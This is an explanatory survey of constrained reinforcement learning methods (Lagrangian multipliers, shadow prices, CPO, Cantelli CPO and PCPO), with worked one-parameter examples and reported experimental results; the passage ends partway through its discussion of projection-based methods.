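# Constrained policy optimization without learned multipliers: methods, guarantees and hidden prices

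## Constrained learning problems and what a multiplier is

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a reward while keeping a second quantity, called the cost, under a stated limit. For a walking robot, the reward might be the distance it covers and the cost the number of things it knocks over. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the reward, so the designer has to subtract from it to penalize anything the agent should avoid.

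OpenAI has explained the difference between ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer has to set the fine. If it is too small, the car will learn that some collisions are worth paying for, and if it is too large, the car may learn to stay parked. A designer who starts from a safety standard usually has a maximum collision rate in mind, not a fine. Constrained learning lets the designer specify that rate without having to set a fine.

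It is less clear that the fine has gone away. The most common training procedure, the Lagrangian method, searches for a number that acts as the fine, called a multiplier, and adjusts it during training. Other procedures keep no such number, which may appeal to anyone who dislikes the idea of a fine for collisions. Whether they really avoid a multiplier depends on the definition, because the term is used for several different things.

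### The constrained problem

A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. In every state, it gives each available action a probability. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards and a stream of costs. The expected reward J(π) and the expected cost J_C(π) are the totals of these streams, averaged over all possible runs. The totals usually include a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later amounts count for less.

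A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximize and one or more expected costs to keep at or below fixed limits. With a single cost and a limit d, the task that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set their agents is

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The limit applies to an average over runs, so a policy can do something terrible on one run and still satisfy the constraint if enough other runs stay well below the limit.

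A CMDP with a single decision can show most of what matters about multipliers. The agent takes a risky action with probability x and a safe action otherwise. The risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, while the safe action has neither. The expected reward is therefore 10x and the expected cost is 2x. Since reward rises with x, the best policy under an expected cost limit of 1 reaches that limit at x = 0.5, where the expected reward is 5.

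Real problems are too large to solve by inspection, so learning algorithms improve a policy in small steps. They rely on the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and then follows its policy than if it follows its policy from the start. At x = 0.5 the agent expects a reward of 5, so the risky action has an advantage of 5 and the safe one an advantage of −5. Costs have advantages too, here 1 for the risky action and −1 for the safe one. Agents can estimate advantages from experience. Averaging the old policy's advantages over the states and actions of a new policy gives the exact change in expected reward, after dividing by 1 − γ if there is discounting. For example, raising x to 0.6 gives 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, which matches the rise in expected reward from 5 to 6.

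The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises expected reward fastest. Cost has a gradient too. In the one-choice example, x is the only parameter, and the two gradients are 10 and 2.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree, and about 0.02 for a move from x = 0.5 to x = 0.6. Algorithms track it because their estimates use data collected with the old policy and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. The trust region is the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most some small δ.

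### The Lagrangian and the shadow price

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ has units of reward per unit of cost. The lecture notes *Lagrange Duality* describe the central idea as relaxing a hard constraint by assigning a price to each violation. The formula does this by subtracting λ from the objective for each unit of cost above the limit and adding λ for each unit below it.

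Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give four conditions that tie the best solution to its multiplier, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions. For a CMDP with one limit they read:

- J_C(π) ≤ d: the policy respects the limit.
- λ ≥ 0: cost never counts in the agent's favour.
- λ(J_C(π) − d) = 0: either the policy uses its whole allowance or λ is zero.
- ∇J(π) = λ∇J_C(π): the pull of reward and the weighted pull of cost cancel.

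In the one-choice example the last condition is 10 = 2λ, so λ = 5. The third condition, complementary slackness, means that a limit which does not bind has no price. Suppose the limit were 3. The agent could then take the risky action every time at a cost of 2, and λ would be 0. (The ceiling of x = 1 would stop the climb in place of the limit.)

In a convex problem with a strictly feasible solution, meaning one that stays strictly below the limit, a solution is optimal if and only if it meets the KKT conditions. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a policy that meets the conditions may not be optimal.

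The 5 measures how fast the best attainable reward rises as the limit is loosened. In the example, the best reward under a limit of d is 5d when d is at most 2, and 10 after that, so loosening the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the best reward from 5 to 5.5. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove more generally that where the best value changes smoothly with the limit, its rate of change is the optimal multiplier. Economists call this rate the shadow price. For a manufacturer, it is how much a little more of a scarce material would be worth per unit.

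The multiplier is a shadow price that gives the rate of gain only for small changes in the limit. At a rate of 5, raising the limit from 1 to 4 would add 15, but the actual gain is 5 because the agent has no more risk to take once the limit reaches 2. The multiplier times the increase in the limit is an upper bound on the gain. At d = 2, the slope drops from 5 to 0, and any λ between 0 and 5 satisfies the conditions. A problem can therefore have a unique optimal policy without having a unique shadow price.

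In a realistic task, we can't calculate the slope from a formula, but we can estimate it. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, using 25 different fixed weights per task and ten runs per weight, then plotted reward against cost. In a task where the agent moves in circles, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and much flatter above it. In a task with a hopping robot, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flattens, and steepens again beyond about 300. The shadow price of a collision, or of excess speed, therefore depends on the task and on where the designer sets the limit.

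### Why a fixed weight does not find the answer

In the one-choice example, replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost and training the agent in the ordinary way does not work, even if 5 is the right multiplier. A better guess at the weight would not fix this.

With a weight of 4, the agent maximizes 10x − 8x = 2x, so it always takes the risky action and its cost is 2, double the limit. With a weight of 6, it maximizes −2x, so it never takes the risky action, which is safe but earns nothing. The agent chooses x = 1 at every weight below 5 and x = 0 at every weight above 5. At exactly 5, the objective is zero for every x, so the policy x = 0.5 only ties with every other policy, including the one that breaks the limit most, and no fixed weight selects it.

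The same thing happens in less artificial problems. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. If the weights on both regions are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, the most it can, and does not meet the requirements. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that region and stays there. If both weights equal 1, all three places give the same reward, so every policy is equally good.

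Their explanation is general. A problem with a reward and no constraint always has an optimal deterministic policy, but a constrained problem often has only randomized solutions, because the agent must mix to land exactly on the limit. The best constrained policy also maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, so when that policy must be randomized, it ties with a deterministic one. This happens even though CMDPs have no duality gap under mild conditions, meaning that the maximum of the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier equals the best reward attainable under the constraint. In the one-choice example, the Lagrangian at λ = 5 equals 5 for every x, which is the correct optimal value but doesn't show which x to choose.

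A fixed weight can do worse outside CMDPs. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) consider minimizing cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below some level between 0 and 1. A penalty coefficient under 1 gives the solution π/2, which violates the constraint, and a coefficient over 1 gives 0, which satisfies it by more than necessary. Setting the coefficient to the true multiplier does not help, because the correct solution is not among the tied minimizers of the penalized objective.

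Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce a case in which the goal is to remove half of a neural network's parameters, and it takes seven runs, each with a different coefficient, to get close enough to that target.

### Learning the multiplier

Lagrangian methods avoid the guessing by adjusting the multiplier during training. After each policy update the algorithm measures the cost and sets

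λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. If the cost is above the limit, λ rises and the next policy update puts more weight on cost. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. This is a learned multiplier: a number that the algorithm stores between updates and changes by a rule of its own.

On the one-choice example the rule behaves oddly. Start at the right answer, x = 0.5, but with λ = 0. At each update the agent moves x by 0.001 times the current gradient, 10 − 2λ, and then λ changes with α = 1. These are the rounded results:

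| Update | x | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 75 | 0.34 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 |

When λ is zero, x rises. Once the cost exceeds its limit, λ grows too, but x keeps rising until λ reaches 5, the correct value. By then x is about 0.66 and the cost is about 1.32. Since the cost is still over the limit, λ keeps growing, and it reaches 10 by the time x falls back to its correct value of 0.5. This large λ then pushes x well below 0.5. After roughly a hundred updates, x and λ are back where they started, and the cycle repeats without converging.

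Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain this with control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The learned multiplier is a running total of past violations, which makes the method a form of what engineers call integral control. A running total lags behind the quantity it adds up. In a 100-update cycle, λ lags cost by a quarter of the cycle, or 90 degrees, so cost peaks at update 25 and λ at update 50. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot with a neural network.

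Whether the cycle dies out depends on damping, for which they also give a formula. The damping comes from the curvature of the reward and λ times the curvature of the cost. In the one-choice example, reward and cost are both straight lines, so there is no damping and the system keeps swinging, like a pendulum without friction.

The speed of the multiplier also matters. With α = 0.1 instead of 1, x would climb to about 1, and the cost to about 2, before turning back. But proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have generally assumed that the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues infer from this that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is still small and excessive caution once it has grown large.

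Over a full cycle x averages 0.5, so the cost averages 1 and the reward 5, as the designer wanted, although about half of the individual policies exceed the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a version of this for CMDPs in general, assuming that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the algorithm fully re-optimizes the policy for each new λ. In the long run the agent's behaviour meets every limit on average, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. They also warn that if training stops at an arbitrary moment, the policy at that moment may not be a good one. They therefore keep updating the multiplier after training ends, and the finished agent uses the current λ to choose each action.

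Others try to damp the swings. Stooke and colleagues add a term to λ that is proportional to the current violation, and optionally another that depends on how fast the cost is changing. In the one-choice example, a proportional term with a coefficient of about 32 removes the oscillation, and the cost peaks near 1.12 before settling at 1. Ramirez and colleagues used a controller of this kind and recovered the correct answer to their sine and cosine problem at every level they tried. Belouadah and colleagues leave the update rule unchanged and add an extra weight on cost that applies only during a violation. During that time, the policy trades reward against cost at a higher rate than the stored λ.

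### Four numbers that go by the name of price

A fixed weight is the simplest case. The designer picks it before training, based on a judgment, or at least a guess, about how much reward a unit of cost is worth. Ramirez and colleagues point out that lowering a penalty coefficient seems only to tune the software, whereas relaxing a limit visibly changes the problem.

With a learned multiplier, the designer chooses the limit and a step size, and the history of violations determines its value, so nobody makes that judgment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. In the one-choice example, λ = 10 at update 50 is the rate at which the algorithm trades reward against cost in its next update, but it does not follow that a unit of cost is worth 10 there.

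Some algorithms store no multiplier but solve a small constrained problem at each policy update. That problem has its own multiplier, which the algorithm uses for one step and then discards. In the one-choice example, this multiplier would be 0 when a step leaves the cost under the limit and 5 when the limit shortens the step.

The shadow price is a property of the problem, whatever algorithm solves it. Suppose we try every value of x from 0 to 1, discard those with a cost above 1 and keep the best of the rest. This search uses no weights or multipliers, but it still ends at x = 0.5, where one more unit of permitted cost is worth 5 units of reward.

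Putting a price on a good implies that enough reward would make up for losing it. Many people believe that no amount of reward would make up for losing some goods, such as a human life. Someone who set a limit to keep such a good from being traded for reward could reasonably object to a training method that computes a price for it anyway.

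## Trust-region methods that recompute the multiplier at every update

Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017, and many later methods build on it. At each update, CPO collects runs with the current policy and uses them to estimate how reward and cost would change under slightly different policies. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among nearby policies whose estimated cost is within the limit. To find that policy, CPO solves for a multiplier, which it uses once and discards instead of learning it across updates.

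Achiam and colleagues chose this design for safety, because they wanted every policy during training to come close to respecting the limit. A learned multiplier may eventually lead to an acceptable policy, but a robot arm that learns on a factory floor can hurt someone long before then.

### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

CPO has to judge the cost of a new policy before running it. The exact formula from the previous section averages the old policy's cost advantages over the new policy's states and actions. The new policy's actions are easy to work out for any given state, but nobody knows yet which states it will visit. CPO therefore takes the states that the old policy visited and asks what the new policy would do there:

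estimated J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (average of A_C over old states and new actions) / (1 − γ).

Suppose a robot has learned to walk slowly near a ledge. Its data may show that walking a little faster is harmless everywhere it has been, but if the extra speed makes it drift closer to the ledge, an estimate based on that data will miss the extra cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this error. It depends on two quantities. The total variation distance, D_TV, is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn one policy into the other in a given state. The other quantity, ε, comes from averaging the cost advantage over the new policy's actions in each state and taking the largest such average, ignoring its sign. The true cost of the new policy exceeds the estimate by at most

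2γε/(1 − γ)² × (average D_TV over the states that the old policy visits).

The proof first bounds how far the new policy's distribution of states can drift from the old policy's. Different actions lead to different later states, and these differences build up over a run, so the distance between the two distributions can be as large as 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average D_TV. Each unit of that distance changes the average cost advantage by at most ε, and dividing by 1 − γ converts the per-step average into a total. The one-choice example has only one state, which every policy visits, so the estimate is exact there.

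Achiam and colleagues show that keeping the estimated cost plus the worst-case error below the limit at each update would keep every policy within the limit, as long as the first one is. But when γ is close to 1, the error term is so large that the policy might hardly change. CPO leaves out the error term and relies on the trust region to keep the error small.

### The update

In its ideal form, CPO maximizes the estimated reward over all policies that have an estimated cost of at most d and an average KL divergence of at most δ from the current policy. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, even this problem is too expensive to solve directly. Since the trust region is small, CPO approximates reward and cost as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, g the reward gradient, b the cost gradient, and c = J_C(π) − d the amount by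 which the current policy exceeds the limit, which is negative if the policy is below it. The problem becomes

maximize gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the KL divergence and measures how much the agent's behaviour changes when its parameters change. The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, narrow in directions where a small parameter change alters behaviour a lot. The cost limit rules out part of this ellipsoid, and the best step goes to the remaining point that is furthest along g.

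This small problem is convex, so the KKT conditions identify its solution whenever some step satisfies both constraints with room to spare. There are two multipliers, λ for the cost limit and μ for the trust region. At the best step g = λb + μHΔ, and therefore

Δ = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb).

The expression in brackets is the gradient of the Lagrangian from the previous section, so CPO steps in the same direction as a Lagrangian method with the same trust region and the same λ. The value of μ affects only the step length.

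To find λ and μ, CPO solves the dual problem, in which the multipliers are the unknowns. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and S = bᵀH⁻¹b, the dual is

minimize (q − 2λr + λ²S)/(2μ) − λc + μδ over λ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0.

However large the neural network is, a problem with one cost has only these two unknowns, and Achiam and colleagues solve it with a formula. If the best step in the trust region stays within the cost limit, λ is 0 and μ is √(q/(2δ)). Otherwise

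λ = (r + μc)/S, with μ = √((q − r²/S)/(2δ − c²/S)).

Working with H takes the most computation, because H has millions of entries when the network has thousands of parameters. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure, to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b without inverting H. Belouadah and colleagues still regard the computation involving H as the main drawback of trust-region methods, since simpler methods often perform as well.

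### A multiplier computed from scratch

Achiam and colleagues write that, unlike methods that learn multipliers, CPO "computes new dual variables [multipliers] from scratch at each update". In the one-choice example, let H = 1 and δ = 0.0002, so that x can change by at most 0.02 per update.

At x = 0.45 the cost is 0.9. A full step to x = 0.47 raises the cost to 0.94, which is still below the limit of 1, so λ = 0. At x = 0.495 the cost is 0.99, and a full step would raise it to 1.03. The limit cuts the step to 0.005, so the agent lands on x = 0.5, and λ = 10/2 = 5. This value doesn't depend on how the agent reached 0.495 or how often it broke the limit before. The learned multiplier in the previous section took 25 updates to rise from 0 to 5 and then kept rising to 10.

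Since 5 is also the shadow price, CPO seems to have found the true price in a single update. But it did so only because the example has one parameter. Suppose that the policy has a second parameter, y, which adds 3 to the reward per unit and has no effect on cost. It could be the agent's speed on a stretch of road where there is nothing to hit. As long as y is well below its maximum, the shadow price is still 5, because one more unit of permitted cost still lets x rise by 0.5. With H as the identity matrix and the same δ, the formula gives:

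| Cost before the update | λ | Change in x | Change in y | Cost after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | +0.019 | +0.006 | 0.99 |
| 0.97 | 3.3 | +0.015 | +0.013 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | +0.005 | +0.019 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 5.0 | 0 | +0.020 | 1.00 |
| 1.01 | 5.4 | −0.005 | +0.019 | 1.00 |
| 1.03 | 6.7 | −0.015 | +0.013 | 1.00 |

The λ in this table is also a shadow price, but for the problem of choosing one step. At a cost of 0.97, the agent can use part of its step for y, so permission to use more x is worth only 3.3. At a cost of 1.03, the agent has to use much of its step to get back to the limit, which leaves less for y, so a looser limit would be worth 6.7. With a larger trust region, all of these values would be closer to 5. CPO's multiplier therefore depends on the current policy and on δ, which the designer chooses for reasons unrelated to the value of reward or the badness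 of cost.

Comparing CPO with fixed penalties, Achiam and colleagues write that it "automatically picks penalty coefficients", which they saw as an advantage over having the designer guess them. They did not present CPO as a way to avoid trading reward against cost.

### When the step fails

CPO computes each step using linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, so the proposed step may violate the actual constraints. It therefore uses a backtracking line search, which tries the full step, re-estimates the cost and KL divergence, and shortens the step until both are acceptable. These estimates use trajectories collected with the old policy, so the search can catch errors from the linear and quadratic approximations but not errors that arise because the new policy visits different states.

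Sometimes there is no acceptable step at all. In the table above, a single update can lower the cost by at most 0.04, so an agent with a cost of 1.05 cannot get back to the limit in one update. In general this happens when c is positive and c² is greater than 2δS. CPO then ignores reward and takes the longest step that the trust region allows in the direction that lowers cost fastest:

Δ = −√(2δ/S) H⁻¹b.

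In the example, x falls by 0.02 and the cost drops from 1.05 to 1.01, after which normal updates resume. The recovery step follows from the ordinary update, with the agent behaving as if λ were infinite. As the cost before the update approaches 1.04, λ grows without bound and the reward gradient has less and less effect on the direction of the step. Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery step on these grounds.

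They also recommend a safety margin, because the real update differs from the ideal one through many approximations. They add this margin by cost shaping, which adds a second term to the cost of each state and applies the limit to the total. In most of their experiments, the extra term was the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, either 5 or 20, as predicted by a small neural network that they retrained at every update. The extra term makes the constraint stricter and gives the agent some warning, since the cost starts to rise before the agent reaches the unsafe state.

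Researchers still use CPO's components. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) combines the environment's cost with an intrinsic cost, solves CPO's local problem with its two multipliers, and takes steps to reduce cost when the policy exceeds the limit.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The trust region limits the average KL divergence to δ, which limits the average D_TV to √(δ/2). Substituting this into the error bound gives CPO's guarantee for a single update:

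J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, √(2δ) is about 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the guarantee allows the new policy to exceed the limit by about 140. If each step has a cost of at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the allowed violation is larger than any policy could produce. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments. For the same ε, those values would allow an excess of about 563, while the largest possible cost would be 200.

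The definition of ε gives a bound that needs no trust region. If the average cost advantage is at most 0.1 in every state, the new policy's cost exceeds the old one's by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, whichever states it visits. For a policy that starts on the limit, CPO's bound is tighter than this only when δ is below about 0.00005.

The bound is therefore useless as a safety certificate at ordinary settings, but it does show how the worst case depends on those settings. The worst-case excess goes to zero as δ does. With the numbers above, guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which makes each step about 140 times shorter. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because ε also tends to shrink as the new policy gets closer to the old one. The bound also grows with the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), so doubling the horizon makes it about four times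 as large.

Violations also don't accumulate under this bound, because it starts from d regardless of the previous policy's cost. Every update therefore has the same worst case. A learned multiplier provides no comparable guarantee for individual updates. But the proof assumes that CPO solves its ideal update exactly, using the true advantages, and it doesn't cover recovery steps.

### The 2017 experiments

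Because CPO's guarantee is so weak, the case for it in 2017 depended on experiments. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two kinds of simulated task. In the Circle tasks, the agent earned reward for running around a large circle but incurred a cost whenever it left a narrow strip across the middle. In the Gather tasks, it earned a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, which attempted only the Circle task.

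The main comparison was with a method that learns the multiplier. To make it fair, Achiam and colleagues gave that method the same trust-region steps and line search as their own, so the two differed mostly in how they set λ. They also tried two learning rates for the multiplier and reported the better one.

CPO kept the cost close to its limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly on the limit in the two point-mass tasks. In four of the five tasks, this was the shaped cost, which includes the predicted danger. With the learned multiplier, the policy usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. In the four-legged robot's Circle task, the cost stayed near the limit for about 350 updates. Then the robot learned to run, and the cost rose sharply because the multiplier could not increase quickly enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 prevented violations in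 the point-mass tasks, but could substantially reduce the reward.

Achiam and colleagues also compared CPO with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. In the Circle task with the four-legged robot, agents with a penalty of 1 incurred very high costs, while those with a penalty of 5 avoided cost but never learned to earn reward. The one-choice example shows a similar abrupt change when a fixed weight passes 5.

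CPO came close to meeting the limit on the true cost even without cost shaping, and adding the shaping removed nearly all of the remaining violation. At the time, this suggested that CPO's approximations were a minor problem that a modest safety margin could fix.

### Oscillation around the limit

Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contradicts the 2017 result, reporting that CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly every task of a harder benchmark while Lagrangian methods mostly met it. CPO's estimated cost stayed within the limit, so Achiam suspected that the violations came from the gap between estimated and true cost, an error that the 2017 bound leaves much room for. The benchmark version of CPO also lacked cost shaping, so it had no margin to absorb this error.

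Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) argue in *Embedding Safety into RL* that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it, because its estimates of cost advantages are noisy and because the constraint affects the update only when the policy is already close to the limit.

Both problems occur in the one-choice example. At x = 0.45, where λ is 0, CPO takes the same step as an unconstrained algorithm. It keeps taking full steps until the next one would break the limit, and whether it then stays within the limit depends on the accuracy of its estimates. If x is 0.495 and a lucky batch of runs gives a measured cost of 0.95 instead of the true 0.99, CPO allows a full step to x = 0.515, where the true cost is 1.03. An error in the cost gradient has a similar effect. If the estimate is 1 instead of 2, CPO allows a step of 0.01 instead of 0.005, and the cost rises to 1.01. The next batch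 may reveal the violation and lead CPO to move the agent back, but another error can push it over the limit again.

CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at every update, so the multiplier has no lag, and these swings have a different cause from those of a learned multiplier. A learned multiplier averages out some of the noise by adding up violations over many updates, while CPO relies on the latest batch. Its target is also the limit itself, so if errors are equally likely in either direction, about half of its policies will exceed the limit unless the designer adds a margin.

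Achiam and colleagues had already encountered one form of this problem in 2017. With the more complex robots, their usual advantage estimator greatly exaggerated the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps until they changed the estimator. An exaggerated gradient is dangerous when the policy is over the cost limit, because a small corrective step then appears to be enough.

Milosevic and colleagues reshape the trust region with a barrier, so that the constraint affects the step before the agent reaches the limit. Another approach keeps the trust region and changes what the constraint measures.

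### Limiting the chance of a costly run

Even if CPO held the expected cost exactly at its limit in the one-choice example, half of all runs would have a cost of 2, double the limit.

In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) adapt CPO to limit the average cost of the worst runs, for example the worst 2%, but keep its local problem and recovery step. To make the calculation practical, they assume that the total cost of a run follows a normal distribution. For the worst 2% of runs, the constraint then requires the expected cost to be at least about 2.4 standard deviations below the limit.

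Cantelli CPO, which Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, call Canary, makes no such assumption. The designer chooses a limit d and the largest acceptable probability p that a run will exceed it. The method relies on Cantelli's inequality: for any distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a result at least k above the mean is at most σ²/(σ² + k²). Setting k to the distance between the expected cost and the limit, and requiring that this chance be at most p, gives

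(1/p − 1)σ² ≤ (d − J_C)², with J_C ≤ d.

For p = 0.02 the factor on the left is 49, so the expected cost has to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The margin is this large because it has to be sufficient for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. In the one-choice example, if at most 2% of runs may exceed a cost of 1, x can be as high as 0.02. The Cantelli constraint permits only about x = 0.005, which reduces both the risk and the reward to a quarter.

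Tangri and Calliess need to express the variance of the cost as a sum over steps to apply CPO's method, so they keep a running total of the cost. Without discounting, if the total so far is y and the next step has cost c, the square of the total rises by c² + 2yc. This increase can serve as a second cost, with its own advantage function, as long as the agent's state includes y.

The local problem then has two linearized cost constraints, one from Cantelli's inequality and one that keeps the expected cost below d, so with the trust region there are three multipliers to compute at each update. If no step satisfies both cost constraints, the algorithm gets as close as it can to meeting the Cantelli constraint while keeping the expected cost below d. If no step can do that, it lowers the expected cost, as CPO does.

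The change also reduces noise, because the mean and variance use information from every run that has any cost. Limiting the probability of a costly run by counting such runs relies on far fewer of them. If only 2% of runs exceed the limit, a batch of 100 contains about two. Tangri and Calliess prove that, under some regularity assumptions, the relative error of their constraint stays bounded as p shrinks, whereas the error from counting keeps growing. This advantage disappears in tasks where most runs have no cost.

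They compared their method with a version of CPO that counts the runs over the limit and tries to keep them below 2%. The results are averages over the second half of training, from 30 training runs per method and task:

| Task | Method | Runs over the limit | Training runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a battery | Cantelli CPO | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
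| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Navigation around hazards | Cantelli CPO | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | Cantelli CPO | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Cantelli CPO was much more reliable, and its share of runs over the limit fluctuated less in all three tasks. Its reward was 30% to 67% lower than CPO's, although some of CPO's extra reward came from breaking the limit. A fairer comparison may be with a trust-region method that limits the average cost of the worst runs without assuming a normal distribution. In the navigation task, that method met the target as often as Cantelli CPO and earned an average reward of 6.4, though with a wide margin of error.

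The experiments also cast doubt on the normal distribution that Kim and Oh assume. In the battery task, the typical final policy had an expected cost about six standard deviations below the limit. Under a normal distribution, roughly one run in a billion would exceed the limit, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case guarantee to their constraint, but the bound still has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. They did not discount costs in their experiments, so γ was 1 for the cost and the formula gives no finite bound. The low violation rates came from the seven-standard-deviation margin and the steadier estimates.

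## Methods that take a reward step and project back

CPO looks for a single step that raises reward and respects the limit, but no such step exists when the policy is too far over the limit. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this problem with a method called PCPO, which first takes a step to raise reward, ignoring the limit. If the new policy breaks the limit, PCPO then moves to the nearest policy that respects it, a move known as a projection.

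### The update

The reward step goes as far as the trust region allows in the direction H⁻¹g. The projection uses the same straight-line estimate of cost as CPO, so it looks for the nearest policy with c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0. If KL divergence measures the distance, the two moves add up to

Δ = ηH⁻¹g − νH⁻¹b, with η = √(2δ/q) and ν = max(0, (ηr + c)/S).

The other symbols mean the same as in CPO's update, where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost and c is the current excess over the limit. The sum ηr + c is the estimated excess after the reward step. If it is negative, ν is zero and the projection leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise ν is just large enough to bring the estimated cost back to d. With several limits, PCPO projects onto each in turn.

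Yang and colleagues derive ν from the KKT conditions of the projection problem, where it is the multiplier of the cost limit. That problem minimizes a distance, however, so ν measures how much closer the agent could stay to the policy it reached with the reward step if the limit were slightly looser. It is not in units of reward. Dividing by η converts it, because the update is also

Δ = ηH⁻¹(g − (ν/η)b),

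which has the same form as CPO's update with λ = ν/η.

In the one-choice example, let H = 1 and δ = 0.005, so that the reward step raises x by 0.1:

| Start | After the reward step | After the projection | η | ν | λ = ν/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 7.5 |

When the agent starts on the limit, the projection has to undo the whole reward step, and the ratio equals the shadow price, 5. When it starts at 0.45, half of the reward step only uses up slack, so the correction and the ratio are both half as large. When it starts at 0.55, the projection also has to remove the existing violation.

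CPO would make the same move from 0.45 to 0.50, but with λ = 5. The policy change alone therefore does not determine the implied multiplier. The two values differ because CPO solves for μ and λ together, with λ = (r + μc)/S, while PCPO's ratio is the same formula with μ fixed at 1/η, the value μ has when there is no limit.

The two methods also move differently when a second parameter can raise the reward. In this version of the earlier example, the new parameter y adds 3 to the reward per unit and nothing to the cost, and δ = 0.0002. When the cost is at the limit, both methods have λ = 5 and leave x unchanged, but CPO raises y by 0.020 and PCPO by only 0.006. CPO's whole step changes y, whereas most of PCPO's reward step changes x and is then reversed by the projection. When the cost is 1.05, CPO has to ignore reward and still ends at 1.01. PCPO returns to 1.00 in one update and also raises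 y by 0.006, with a ratio of 11.5. It can do this because its trust region restricts only the reward step, so the complete step has a length of about 0.026 although the trust region allows 0.020.

### Two meanings of nearest

Yang and colleagues also tried projecting by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two sets of parameters. The reward step stays the same, but the correction becomes a multiple of b rather than of H⁻¹b, which changes where the algorithm can stop.

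PCPO stops at a policy whose cost equals the limit when the projection exactly cancels the reward step. If the projection uses KL distance, this happens when g = λb, the KKT condition for the original problem. If it uses Euclidean distance, this happens when H⁻¹g = λb, which generally holds at a different policy.

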